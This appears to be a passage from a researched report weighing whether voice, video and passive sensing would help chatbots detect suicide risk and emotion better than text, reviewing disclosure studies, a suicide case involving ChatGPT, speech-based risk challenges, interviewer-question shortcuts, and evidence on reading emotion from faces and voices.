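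In a 2025 study by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants told more to a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. This is the opposite of what the 2014 experiment would suggest, but the study had only 22 participants and their conversations were short. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after a deep conversation, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

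These findings can all be true. People may hold back when they fear judgement and open up when they feel close to someone, and believing that the other party is human can increase both feelings. Which feeling has more effect probably depends on the subject. Fear of judgement should matter more for suicidal thoughts than for the milder topics used in most experiments, but these studies did not test that.

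Some users confide in chatbots about suicide. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat histories donated by users of companion chatbots. Among the conversations in which people disclosed most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People willing to donate their chats may be unusually open, and we can't tell from these percentages whether they had also told a friend or a doctor.

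### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells her story largely through her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Rottenberg had left her job the year before she died and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents blamed on her job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression".

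Reiley says her daughter, Rottenberg, did not tell her parents or her best friend how much she was suffering, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. But Rottenberg had told ChatGPT. Months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with the chatbot, which was playing a therapist named Harry.

Her parents, who had seen her face, heard her voice and known her all her life, saw a driven young woman who was anxious about her future, and they had a reasonable explanation for the anxiety. The chatbot had months of her messages, including suicidal thoughts that would have changed how her family understood that anxiety. It could not observe how she was living when she wasn't typing, compare her messages with what her parents and friend had noticed, or alert anyone. ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line, but it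 is unclear whether she contacted it.

She had already written about her suicidal thoughts, so a camera would have added little about whether she was having them. But the chatbot could not bring in someone able to help. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk.

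Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, since confiding in it could have relieved some of the pressure to tell anyone else. But her daughter might also have told nobody at all without the chatbot, and nobody can observe what she would have done. Nor can one case show how often chatbots keep people from confiding in others, since journalists hear about such conversations when they end in a death and rarely when someone recovers or shows the chat to a friend.

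OpenAI has estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Nobody knows how many of them are hiding any suicidal thoughts from everyone else.

### Whether a microphone or camera would put people off

Users can tell a system more of the truth through text, even if each message carries less evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are in danger, and that 60 of those 100 would type that they are suicidal, while none of the other 900 would. Suppose the system then gets a microphone as accurate as the voice test in the first invented example, which detected strain in 60% of people in danger and 10% of the others. The last column shows how much of the original 0.47 bits of uncertainty the system removes.

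| | In danger and say so | In danger, silent, sound strained | Not in danger, sound strained | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 60 | – | – | 0.23 bits |
| Speaking, nobody put off | 60 | 24 | 90 | 0.27 bits |
| Speaking, half put off | 30 | 42 | 90 | 0.17 bits |

The microphone helps if speaking deters nobody from saying they are suicidal. If half of the people who would have typed it don't say it aloud, the system gets less information than it did from typing. It would still flag more of the people in danger, 72 instead of 60, but it would also flag 90 people who were in no danger. With these numbers, the microphone starts to reduce the system's information overall once about one in five of the people who would have typed the truth don't say it aloud.

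It is uncertain whether real users would fall silent at that rate. Several relevant studies changed what the user saw, not what the machine could see or hear. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer did. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, summarises a counselling study in which users disclosed less when the chatbot's interface included a visual cue. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues cite research in which patients who talked to an animated character became more concerned over time with giving acceptable answers, while those who used a text-based system became less concerned.

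*When AI chatbots understand emotions* compared disclosure across three combinations of commercial chatbot and mode of interaction. Because the chatbot changed along with the mode, the researchers warn against treating the results as a strict test of mode.

The 2014 interview experiment comes closer to testing the effect of sensors. The researchers told the computer group that the system would take in sound and pictures, and these participants still felt less guarded than those who thought a person was watching. Talking to a machine can therefore still have some of its benefit when there is a camera. But every participant faced the camera, so the experiment can't show how much more openly they would have talked without it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the same chatbot by typing, with a microphone or with a camera, and compare what they disclosed.

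Recordings could also make users feel less anonymous. A face or voice can identify someone who types under a false name, and a user may imagine staff or relatives playing the recording later. Gnambs and Kaspar analyzed only anonymous surveys because earlier research had found that computers increased disclosure only when people were anonymous.

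## Models that compare words, voice and video

A microphone that makes some users say less could still be worth having if their voices reveal enough that their words don't. Researchers have tested this by giving programs the words, voice and sometimes video of the same people. A program may do better than chance with voice alone, yet do no better with voice and words together than with words alone. Adding voice may also improve results on one set of recordings but not with new people. To be useful in a chatbot, it would have to improve on words alone for people whose data wasn't used to train the program.

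### How a combined model works

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical combined model, which processes each recording in two ways. It won the 2025 SpeechWellness Challenge, a contest to detect suicide risk from recordings of teenagers.

The audio analysis used three models already trained on large collections of speech. Each model summarised a recording as a long list of numbers, and a small neural network learned which lists went with risk. Older systems instead measure hand-picked features, such as pitch, loudness and jitter.

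For the words, a speech recogniser transcribed the speech, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered five yes-or-no questions about whether the speaker mentioned self-harm, conflict with parents or friends, getting support from someone, harmful or isolating ways of coping, and vigorous exercise. The model had to quote the transcript for every yes. In one example, it based a yes for conflict partly on "my parents say I'm not good enough". A second classifier turned the five answers into a verdict.

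The last step, fusion, combines the two sides. The simplest method is a weighted average:

combined score = w × text score + (1 − w) × audio score

When w is 1, the program ignores the audio. Gao and colleagues combined their models' outputs by voting and gave DeepSeek-R1's vote extra weight. Other teams join the lists of numbers before classifying them, or have the program learn the weights.

A program that receives only audio still receives the speaker's words. One of the three audio models, Whisper, was built for speech recognition, so its output partly reflects what the person said. A score for "audio alone" can therefore overstate how much tone of voice contributes.

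### The SpeechWellness Challenge

Wu, Cui and colleagues, in *The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge*, describe recordings of 600 pupils aged 10 to 18 from 47 schools in Yunfu, southern China. Trained interviewers used the MINI-KID, a structured interview, to classify 300 as currently at risk of suicide and 300 as not at risk. Each pupil answered a question about moments of extreme distress and how they manage them, read an Aesop fable aloud, and described a picture of a facial expression. The three recordings averaged 36, 47 and 24 seconds, respectively.

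The MINI-KID depends on what pupils tell the interviewer, so a pupil who hid suicidal thoughts would count as not at risk. The contest therefore can't show whether a voice reveals suicidal thoughts that the speaker denies. "At risk" describes the pupil's state at the interview, not the probability of later harm. The organisers also removed recordings with fewer than ten words, which excluded teenagers who barely answered and whose words revealed little.

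Teams trained their programs on 400 pupils and adjusted them on another 100, the development set. The organisers withheld the labels of the last 100, the test set. Before the final test, Gao and colleagues checked each model by repeatedly training it on nine tenths of a set of pupils and testing it on the rest. DeepSeek-R1's reading of the answer about distress was right for 65.2% of pupils, compared with 63.6% for the best single audio model. Two older language models scored only 58% and 61% on transcripts of the same answers, so with those models the words would have looked less informative than the sound.

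Roquefort, Ducorroy and Riad took third place using transcripts alone (*In-context learning capabilities of Large Language Models to detect suicide risk*, 2025). They gave a language model four labelled examples and asked it to classify each new pupil.

| System | What it received | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, audio models only | Audio | 71% | 54% |
| Winner, full system | Audio and transcript | 77% | 74% |
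| Third-placed team, best audio model | Audio | 63% | 54% |
| Third-placed team, language model | Transcript | 67% | 68% |
| Organisers' stronger baseline | Audio and transcript | 56% | 61% |

Both audio-only systems fell to 54% on the test set, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about a quarter of the time. Overfitting usually causes such a fall. Teams try many models and combinations and keep whatever does best on the development set, so they pick up some chance patterns in those 100 pupils along with any real signal.

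Transcripts did not prevent overfitting. In *Suicide Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Speech Features* (Marie, Maoudj and colleagues, 2025), one system that combined audio and text scored 70% on the development set but 45% on the test set. The paper's best test score was 56%. A combined system in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) fell from 68% to 54%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the development and test pupils differed in some way.

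With 100 test pupils, each pupil counts for one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82% for the winner and from 58% to 76% for the third-placed system. The winning score is also probably a little lucky, because it was the best of 186 submissions. But luck can't explain all of it, because if all 186 had been independent random guesses, the best would typically have got about 63 or 64 pupils right.

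Adding text to the winner's audio models gained a net 20 pupils, more than chance would easily produce. But a chatbot already has the text, so the relevant gain is from adding audio to text, and Gao and colleagues report no test score for their text models without the audio. The nearest comparison is between the winner's 74% and the third-placed team's 68%, a difference of six pupils between teams that used different language models and methods.

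The 68% may also be partly due to luck. When Roquefort and colleagues repeated the development test with other sets of four examples, accuracy averaged 60% and varied widely. More capable language models would probably read the transcripts better, just as DeepSeek-R1 read them better than its predecessors did.

The audio models may have relied partly on a speaker's sex rather than on signs of distress. In the training and development sets, boys made up 24% of the at-risk pupils and 37% of the others. A program that labelled every girl at risk and every boy not at risk would have been right for 56% of these pupils. Sex is usually easier to guess from a recording than from a transcript, but a text system could ask the user.

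### Altered voices

The organisers had changed the pupils' voices to protect their privacy. The software altered timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, and was meant to preserve rhythm and melody. Roquefort and colleagues blame the alteration for their audio models' poor results.

The evidence suggests that altering the voices has a smaller effect. The organisers' baseline scored 61% on the test set with altered voices and 60% with the originals, although such a weak system may have made little use of the voice in either case. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection*, training an audio language model on recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents describing themselves. Its accuracy was 70.2% with the original voices and 68.0% after the same kind of voice conversion as in the challenge. A loss of about two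 points would not explain the 17-point drop in the winner's audio models.

### What the voice adds to the transcript

Cui and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of what the voice adds. They transcribed each recording and had a speech synthesiser read the transcript aloud, which kept the words but replaced the speaker's tone, pauses and pace. They then trained the same audio language model on the synthetic speech.

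| What the model heard | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 70.2% |
| Recording with an altered voice | 68.0% |
| Synthetic voice reading the transcript | 65.8% |

The original voice therefore raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. With about 122 people in the test set, that is five or six more correct answers, so the true gain could be zero or twice as large.

Transcription errors may account for part of this difference. In the challenge, Wu and colleagues found that a recogniser of the same family got 21.4% of the characters wrong when transcribing the fable. The synthetic speech would have repeated such errors, while the model given the original recording still had the person's actual words. Typed messages have spelling mistakes but no transcription errors. The synthetic voice may also have confused the model by expressing the wrong feeling.

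Other comparisons point in different directions. Kim and colleagues tested four text models on the development set with and without an audio model. For the question about distress, adding the audio lowered the accuracy of three and raised that of the fourth:

| Text model | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with GPT-4o's summaries | 73% | 65% |
| Chinese, with Qwen's summaries | 64% | 69% |
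| English, with GPT-4o's summaries | 66% | 59% |
| English, with Qwen's summaries | 66% | 59% |

Audio can lower accuracy because a program has to learn how much weight to give each channel, and data from 400 pupils may be too little to learn this. Kim and colleagues also trained the combined models differently from the text models, which may explain some of the drops in accuracy.

*Dynamic Fusion Multimodal Network for SpeechWellness Detection* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every combination of audio and text beat either one alone, but the differences are too small to show that either channel helped. On 100 pupils, the text model scored 50%, the audio models 49% and 51%, and the best combination 54%.

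There is better evidence that a voice carries some signal. In *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an audio language model on all ten speaking tasks completed by the 1,223 adolescents. It classified 65.8% correctly from a passage they read aloud and 63.2% from a list of words. About 53% of the whole group was at risk, so labelling everyone at risk would have been correct roughly 53% of the time. Everyone read the same text, so the model must have used their voices or their reading mistakes. Age and sex may also have helped.

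The same model averaged 65.6% across the ten tasks and did best, at 75.8%, on the question about managing distress. That may be because the question invites the most revealing words. The study did not test transcripts without the sound, so it can't show how much wording and tone each contributed.

### When a program learns from the interviewer

Much of the research on depression uses a collection of interviews called DAIC-WOZ. An animated interviewer named Ellie, whom a person controls from another room, talks with 189 people about their lives. Researchers get audio, transcripts and measurements of face and gaze, along with each person's score on a depression questionnaire.

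These studies usually report an F1 score, which is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

*DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) collects the main published results. Four models that used only the participant's words scored 0.60 to 0.84. Five that also read the questions from Ellie, the virtual interviewer, scored 0.77 to 0.86, and four that added voice or video scored 0.85 to 0.96. Most of these scores average the F1 for finding depressed people with the F1 for finding the others.

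The apparent advantage of voice and video in those figures may come from Ellie's questions, which every model with voice or video also received. Burdisso and colleagues showed that a model can classify participants from the questions alone. They trained one model on only the participants' words and another of the same design on only Ellie's. The first scored 0.85 and the second 0.88.

Ellie's operator asked follow-up questions that depended on earlier answers. Someone who said they had been diagnosed with depression might then be asked "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The model learned to detect these questions. A second type of model scored 0.84 on the later half of Ellie's side of the interview, where most of these questions occur, and 0.60 on the first half. Gratch and colleagues' study of suicide interviews had a similar problem, since the interviewers' facial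 expressions may have been reactions to what participants had just told them.

One team in the published results reported models with and without the extra channels, scoring 0.83 with text alone and 0.85 with voice or video added. Researchers compare these scores on a set of only 35 people, 12 of them depressed, so a single person could account for the 0.02 gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that voice or video adds anything to the words.

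In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in two more collections. In the Italian interviews, a model trained on the interviewer's words scored 0.98, against 0.79 for the same kind of model trained on the participants' words. On a separate DAIC-WOZ test set of 47 people, the effect depended on the model. One that relied on keywords still did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62 against 0.59), while one that used more of the context did better with the participants' words (0.68 against 0.53).

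The keyword model had scored 0.88 and 0.85 on the development set, so its score fell by about 0.26 whichever speaker's words it read. That drop is larger than the gap between most of the published text models and the models with voice or video. Rankings based on the development set may therefore be a poor guide to which system would work best for new people.

Ordinary medical consultations can hold similar clues. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) tested language-based programs on transcripts of routine primary care visits and scored them by a measure that rewards high positive predictive value across many cutoffs. A program that counted categories of words scored 0.500 with both speakers' words, 0.278 with the patient's alone and 0.255 with the clinician's alone. The scores of two programs that represented the meaning of longer passages fell much less when they had only one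 speaker's words.

A clinician's questions are useful evidence because they reflect what the clinician has noticed or read in the notes. If developers train a chatbot's risk detector on conversations between patients and professionals, the detector may depend on suspicions reflected in the professional's questions, which will be missing when people use the chatbot.

### New people and new recordings

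A program can also learn to recognise where a recording came from. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combined five collections of recordings from 590 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian, including part of DAIC-WOZ. In the Italian collection, 52% of speakers were depressed, compared with 11% in one of the Mandarin collections.

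Polak and colleagues calculated that a program would have an AUC of 0.70 without learning anything about depression, just by rating everyone in the Italian collection of recordings as more likely to be depressed. Real programs could easily do this, since simple classifiers identified a recording's collection from its sound with at least 97.5% accuracy.

When Polak and colleagues mixed the collections and tested on speakers the program had not heard, six ways of representing the sound gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73. When they trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, the AUCs were 0.43 to 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then selected speakers so that each collection had about the same share of depressed people, and checked two of the representations again. The gap between the two kinds of test fell from 0.11 to −0.03 for one and from 0.21 to 0.02 for the other.

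Moving to a new collection was a severe test because it changed the language, the speaking task, the microphones and the definition of depression all at once. Polak and colleagues also used simple classifiers, and a system trained more thoroughly might do better. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), however, found that programs that detected depression from sound lost only a little accuracy when tested on people with multiple sclerosis who spoke another language, and that one type of feature showed no drop.

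Some vocal signs of depression may carry over to new groups, but testing a model on new speakers from the same dataset can't establish that they do. A chatbot's users would differ from the training speakers in their phones, rooms, accents and reasons for talking.

### Voice screening outside the laboratory

One company tested its voice tool on a far larger group. For *Evaluation of an AI-based voice biomarker tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each spoke freely for at least 25 seconds and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

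Mazur and colleagues reported that the tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%. In 20% of cases it returned no result and recommended that a clinician evaluate the person. With that sensitivity and specificity, if one user in ten were depressed, only about 23% of the people flagged would be depressed.

Men accounted for 32% of the depressed people the tool missed but 20% of its false alarms. Depression is generally more common in women, so one would expect men to make up a smaller share of the missed cases than of the false alarms. The reverse pattern suggests that the tool was less likely to flag men than equally depressed women.

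This study is good evidence that speech carries a signal of depression in a large and varied group, but it doesn't show that the signal adds to text. The study judged the tool against a nine-question questionnaire that anyone can fill in on a screen, so the tool was estimating, with many errors, what typed answers would have shown directly. The tool could still help with people who won't fill in a questionnaire or who answer it falsely. But the study couldn't measure whether it helps with false answers, because it counted the questionnaire as correct. It also didn't test for suicide risk.

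The company, Kintsugi, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a presentation that it had later compared its tool with clinicians' interviews in a double-blind study, but the slides give no accuracy figures for that study. A successor to the published model uses only the acoustic properties of speech, according to AlphaNeural's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, a copy of Kintsugi's description. Researchers could find out whether sound helps by testing that model against a transcript of the same speech, and then testing the two together.

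Kintsugi has since announced that it is closing its commercial operations and releasing its work publicly. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work over four years of dealings with the FDA but never filed for authorisation, although Kintsugi's own slides refer to a submission. The closure had financial and regulatory causes as well as scientific ones, so it doesn't show how well the tool worked. Releasing the models allows other researchers to test them on new people.

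### Sensing without asking

Passive sensing goes further than a voice test by collecting signals such as movement, sleep and typing rhythm without asking the person anything. A phone can do this for months, and having many days of data from each person creates another way to overestimate accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 people have suicidal thoughts nearly every day and the other 90 almost never do. If researchers train a program on some of each person's days and test it on the rest, it can score very well just by identifying whose phone the data came from. Such a program could not pick out anyone's worse days or make useful predictions for a new user.

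Testing on new people removes that shortcut, and testing within each person shows whether the program detects changes in that person. Neither test shows that phone data adds to what people would report. In the Boston emergency department, a clinician's judgement added almost nothing to patients' answers on a tablet. A fair trial of passive sensing would measure how much the sensors add to answers like those. The sensors might help most on days when a person stops answering, but a phone left on a table all day records much the same data whether its owner is in despair or on holiday.

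## Whether machines can read emotion from voice and face

Some products offer affect recognition, which means automatically labelling a person's emotion from text, voice, face or body signals. This is a narrower claim than detecting depression or suicide risk. A chatbot with a microphone or camera could treat these labels as evidence of distress, but they would help only if the software recognises the expression correctly and the expression reflects what the person feels.

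### What an emotion label describes

Suppose a shop assistant hears of a death in the family, goes back to the till and smiles at a customer. The customer would call the assistant happy, though the assistant feels grief. A program that outputs "happy" has identified the smile and agrees with the customer, but it is wrong about the feeling, which is what matters in judging distress.

*Faking It Isn't Making It* points out that people in posed photographs weren't feeling the emotion they posed, so nobody can check whether their faces showed what they felt or whether observers judged it correctly. Researchers can use the photographs only to study which emotion observers see.

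Tests of machines have the same problem. In some, an actor performs fear and "fearful" counts as the right answer. In others, the right answer is whatever most listeners or viewers chose. Relatively few use what the people in the recordings said they felt. A program can therefore score well by agreeing with observers, who may be wrong. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, readers often disagreed with the writers about the emotion in a post.

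### The case against reading feelings from faces

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues examined what they call the common view, that a scowl reveals anger, a frown sadness, a wide-eyed gasp fear, and so on. Microsoft was then advertising software to detect eight emotional states from video of a face, and said that particular expressions universally communicate these states.

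To infer anger from a scowl, one must know how likely a scowling person is to be angry. According to Barrett and colleagues, four conditions must hold for this inference. People must scowl in most instances of anger (reliability) and rarely scowl when they are not angry (specificity). Both patterns must hold across situations and cultures (generalisability). People must also actually be angry when researchers classify them as angry (validity).

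Barrett and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted face in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. This rate, called reliability or sensitivity, ranged from 15% to 25% across individual emotions. Most studies did not report how often people made the same face without the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, scowls in 20% of those, and scowls in 5% of the rest because they are concentrating, confused or facing the sun. They will scowl 65 times and be angry in 20 of those times. A scowl therefore raises the probability of anger from 10% to 31%. A program that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about two times in three and would miss 80 of the 100 angry moments.

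Smiles are also a weak guide to emotion. A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is often taken as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined studies others had cited as evidence that the smile shows happiness, and judged most of them inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread.

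Evidence from remote societies also counts against the idea that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat rather than fear. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, only 12 of 27 people with little outside contact reliably matched that face to a story about fear. The Hadza did better when they only had to tell a pleasant state from an unpleasant one.

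Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers have no independent measure of emotion to check a face against. Sensors on the body don't provide one, since in anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, what observers infer, or their own assumptions, such as that a spider causes fear. Barrett and colleagues recommend calling a match with any of these "agreement" rather than "accuracy".

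"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but cautions against treating a facial expression as proof of an emotion. It concludes that commercial software detects facial movements, and that using it to decide what people feel is premature.

### What defenders of emotional expressions reply

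Researchers disagree partly about how to describe the same numbers. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were included. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression correlated at .30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

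*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) interprets the same analysis as strong evidence for the link. It estimates the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some relevant studies, including those of amusement.

Both descriptions can be right. A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence for a theory that emotions influence faces, but poor evidence of what one person feels. If both measures follow a bell curve, a program that used facial expression to judge whether someone's emotion was stronger or weaker than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

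Another reply is that researchers have tested the wrong expressions. *Mapping the Passions* argues that six emotions cover only a fraction of what people feel and show. If so, a test of six stereotyped faces would be weak evidence about what a richer analysis of face, body and voice could find. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in gaze, head movements, touch and the voice.

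Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, studied 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and other scenes. Viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe how each video made them feel. The researchers used human and automated descriptions of the viewers' faces to predict what the average viewer of each video had felt.

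| What the prediction used | Correlation, United States | Correlation, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One person's recording | .26 | .14 |
| The average of many people's recordings | .70 | .80 |

Averaging across many faces cancels out individual quirks, so the faces of an audience contain plenty of information about how it feels, which would be useful to a film studio. A chatbot has to judge one user, and for single recordings the correlation between face and feeling is no better than in the older studies of six emotions.

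The single-recording figures may be too low because the researchers compared each face with other viewers' feelings, and a face may reveal more about its owner's. They may also be too high, since participants were asked to use their faces expressively so that others would understand their feelings, and people alone with a chatbot have no such instruction. Several members of the team worked at Hume AI, which offers emotion recognition.

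*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports more agreement across cultures than Barrett and colleagues suggest. Tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and said what the expressions meant to them. A program found 28 dimensions of meaning, which were 63% the same across the countries. But people who imitate a sad face aren't necessarily sad, so the study shows that people across cultures share ideas about what expressions mean, not that their faces reveal their feelings.

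Researchers disagree about how many emotions there are. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes an objection that a method Cowen used in earlier work tends to recover the categories researchers supplied at the start. A distress detector depends less on the number of emotions than on how well a person's face on a given day reflects what they feel, and the defenders' own data show that this link is weak.

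### How test recordings flatter the software

Acted recordings make the task easier. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces matched the stereotypes much more closely than the faces people made during real emotional episodes. Voice researchers also rely on acting. In one widely used collection, two women say "Say the word" followed by different words, in seven emotional tones. Another has 91 actors and only 12 sentences. Such recordings keep the wording constant, which isolates the voice, but they test whether a program recognises what an actor thinks anger should sound like. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found no single face for each emotion, even in its photographs of actors.

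People also agree more about which emotion a face shows when they choose from a fixed list of answers. A 2002 review combined 87 experiments in which more than 22,000 people from over 20 cultures judged emotions. People agreed strongly about faces from their own culture and moderately about others, but 95% of the studies used posed faces, and all but four made people choose from a short list. When people label a face in their own words, agreement is moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones. In one such study, people labeled 17 different facial configurations as happiness and five as anger.

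Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who defends the view that expressions are universal, answers that people in rural India and the United States gave similar free descriptions of a standard set of faces. This is evidence that the list of answer choices does not explain all of the agreement. But it still concerns what observers see in standard photographs, whereas a chatbot's camera would mostly film unposed faces.

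Emotional wording is the most misleading feature in tests of voice, because a program can identify the emotion from the words alone. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, showed this by including three systems that transcribed speech and passed only the text to the language model GPT-4o, so they had no access to tone of voice. All three ranked near the top in emotion detection when compared with 14 audio language models, which take recorded speech as input. The best tied for second place with three audio models, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

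*AHELM* tested emotion detection on two collections. Systems that worked from transcripts scored highest on lines from the television series *Friends*, labelled with seven emotions, so a high score on those lines is no evidence that a model uses the voice. The same systems ranked in the lower half at detecting sarcasm in situation comedies. The researchers suggest that detecting sarcasm depends on tone and on how people interact, while the transcripts showed neither the tone nor who was speaking.

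*The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) examined which parts of an emotion words carry. The researchers took people's ratings of how podcast speakers sounded and compared them with estimates from the transcript and from the sound. They used scales for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to activated) and dominance.

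| Correlation with listeners' ratings | Transcript, best language model | Sound, emotion model |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .63 | .65 |
| Arousal | .38 | .77 |

On these podcasts, a transcript was about as good as the sound for telling whether a speaker seemed to feel good or bad, but much worse for telling how worked up they seemed. The sound model had the advantage of training on recordings from the same collection.

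Yadavalli and colleagues expected longer context to supply some of the information missing from single sentences. Lindevelt and colleagues gave their language models the surrounding text from audiobooks and TED talks, but this did not reliably help. They scored the models against a program's ratings rather than people's, and used small or older open models, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

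If the podcast result holds for people in distress, a typed message would usually show that the writer feels bad but often hide whether they are exhausted or frantic. Busch and colleagues found severe anxiety or agitation in most of the hospital patients who later killed themselves, so the missing information may matter. However, listeners rate how someone sounds, and a frantic person may speak calmly.

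### Whether audio models listen to the voice

An audio language model could in principle combine wording and tone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN to find out whether such models do. It has 7,939 questions, with clips averaging 3.5 seconds, and four conditions:

- The words are neutral, such as "It's eleven o'clock", while the voice expresses an emotion.
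- The words and the voice express the same emotion.
- The words and the voice conflict, as in sarcasm.
- There are no words, only sounds such as laughter, sighs and breathing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average of the models tested. The last column gives the score for always naming the most common emotion.

| Condition | Sound only | Sound and transcript | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
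| Neutral words | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Matching words | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting words | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | – | 32.6% |

With neutral words, random guessing would score 12.5%, so the model got some information from the voice but still misidentified the emotion about two times in three. On laughter and sighs, it scored barely above the same 12.5%, and the best of the other models reached only 22.7%. These models could therefore make very little use of some of the cues that typing removes.

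When words and voice agreed, the transcript alone scored 38.8%, and adding the recording raised the score by 1.4 points. When they conflicted, the models tended to detect that something was wrong and then label nearly everything as ridicule or frustration.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly transcribe. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. On neutral wording, it scored 34.0% from the sound alone but 19.8% when it also had the transcript, apparently because the neutral words led it to give the voice less weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so the conclusion fits some models better than others.

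*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) summarises a study in which four spoken language models labelled emotion based far more on words than on tone, even when told to ignore the words. One proposed cause is that developers build audio models by adapting text-only ones, and the adapted models may still rely mainly on words.

Models can fail to use tone even when they have the information. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of four audio models. In three, the speaker's tone was still strongly represented in the part that produces the answer. The fourth, Phi-4, had lost much of this information when the wording stayed the same across emotions.

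Training can also make models much better at using tone. *SpeechSense* (2026) is a collection of speech designed so that the correct answer depends on how the words are spoken. After training on it, the best audio model reached 57% accuracy and the best text model 27%, and some audio models gained up to 50 percentage points. Because the collection favours tone, the gap between audio and text models doesn't measure how much tone adds in ordinary conversation.

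Better training should therefore fix much of what LISTEN measured, but not the weak link between expression and feeling that Barrett and colleagues describe. A program that recognised every smile would still classify the grieving shop assistant as happy.

### When the answer is "neutral"

Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) at Besimple AI, a California company, tested more recent systems on longer recordings in *VocalAffectBench*. In May and June 2026, they had people perform each short script in three assigned emotions, with wording that could suit any of them. One reviewer checked that each performance matched its label. The benchmark has 280 English clips averaging 30 seconds, 40 for each of seven labels.

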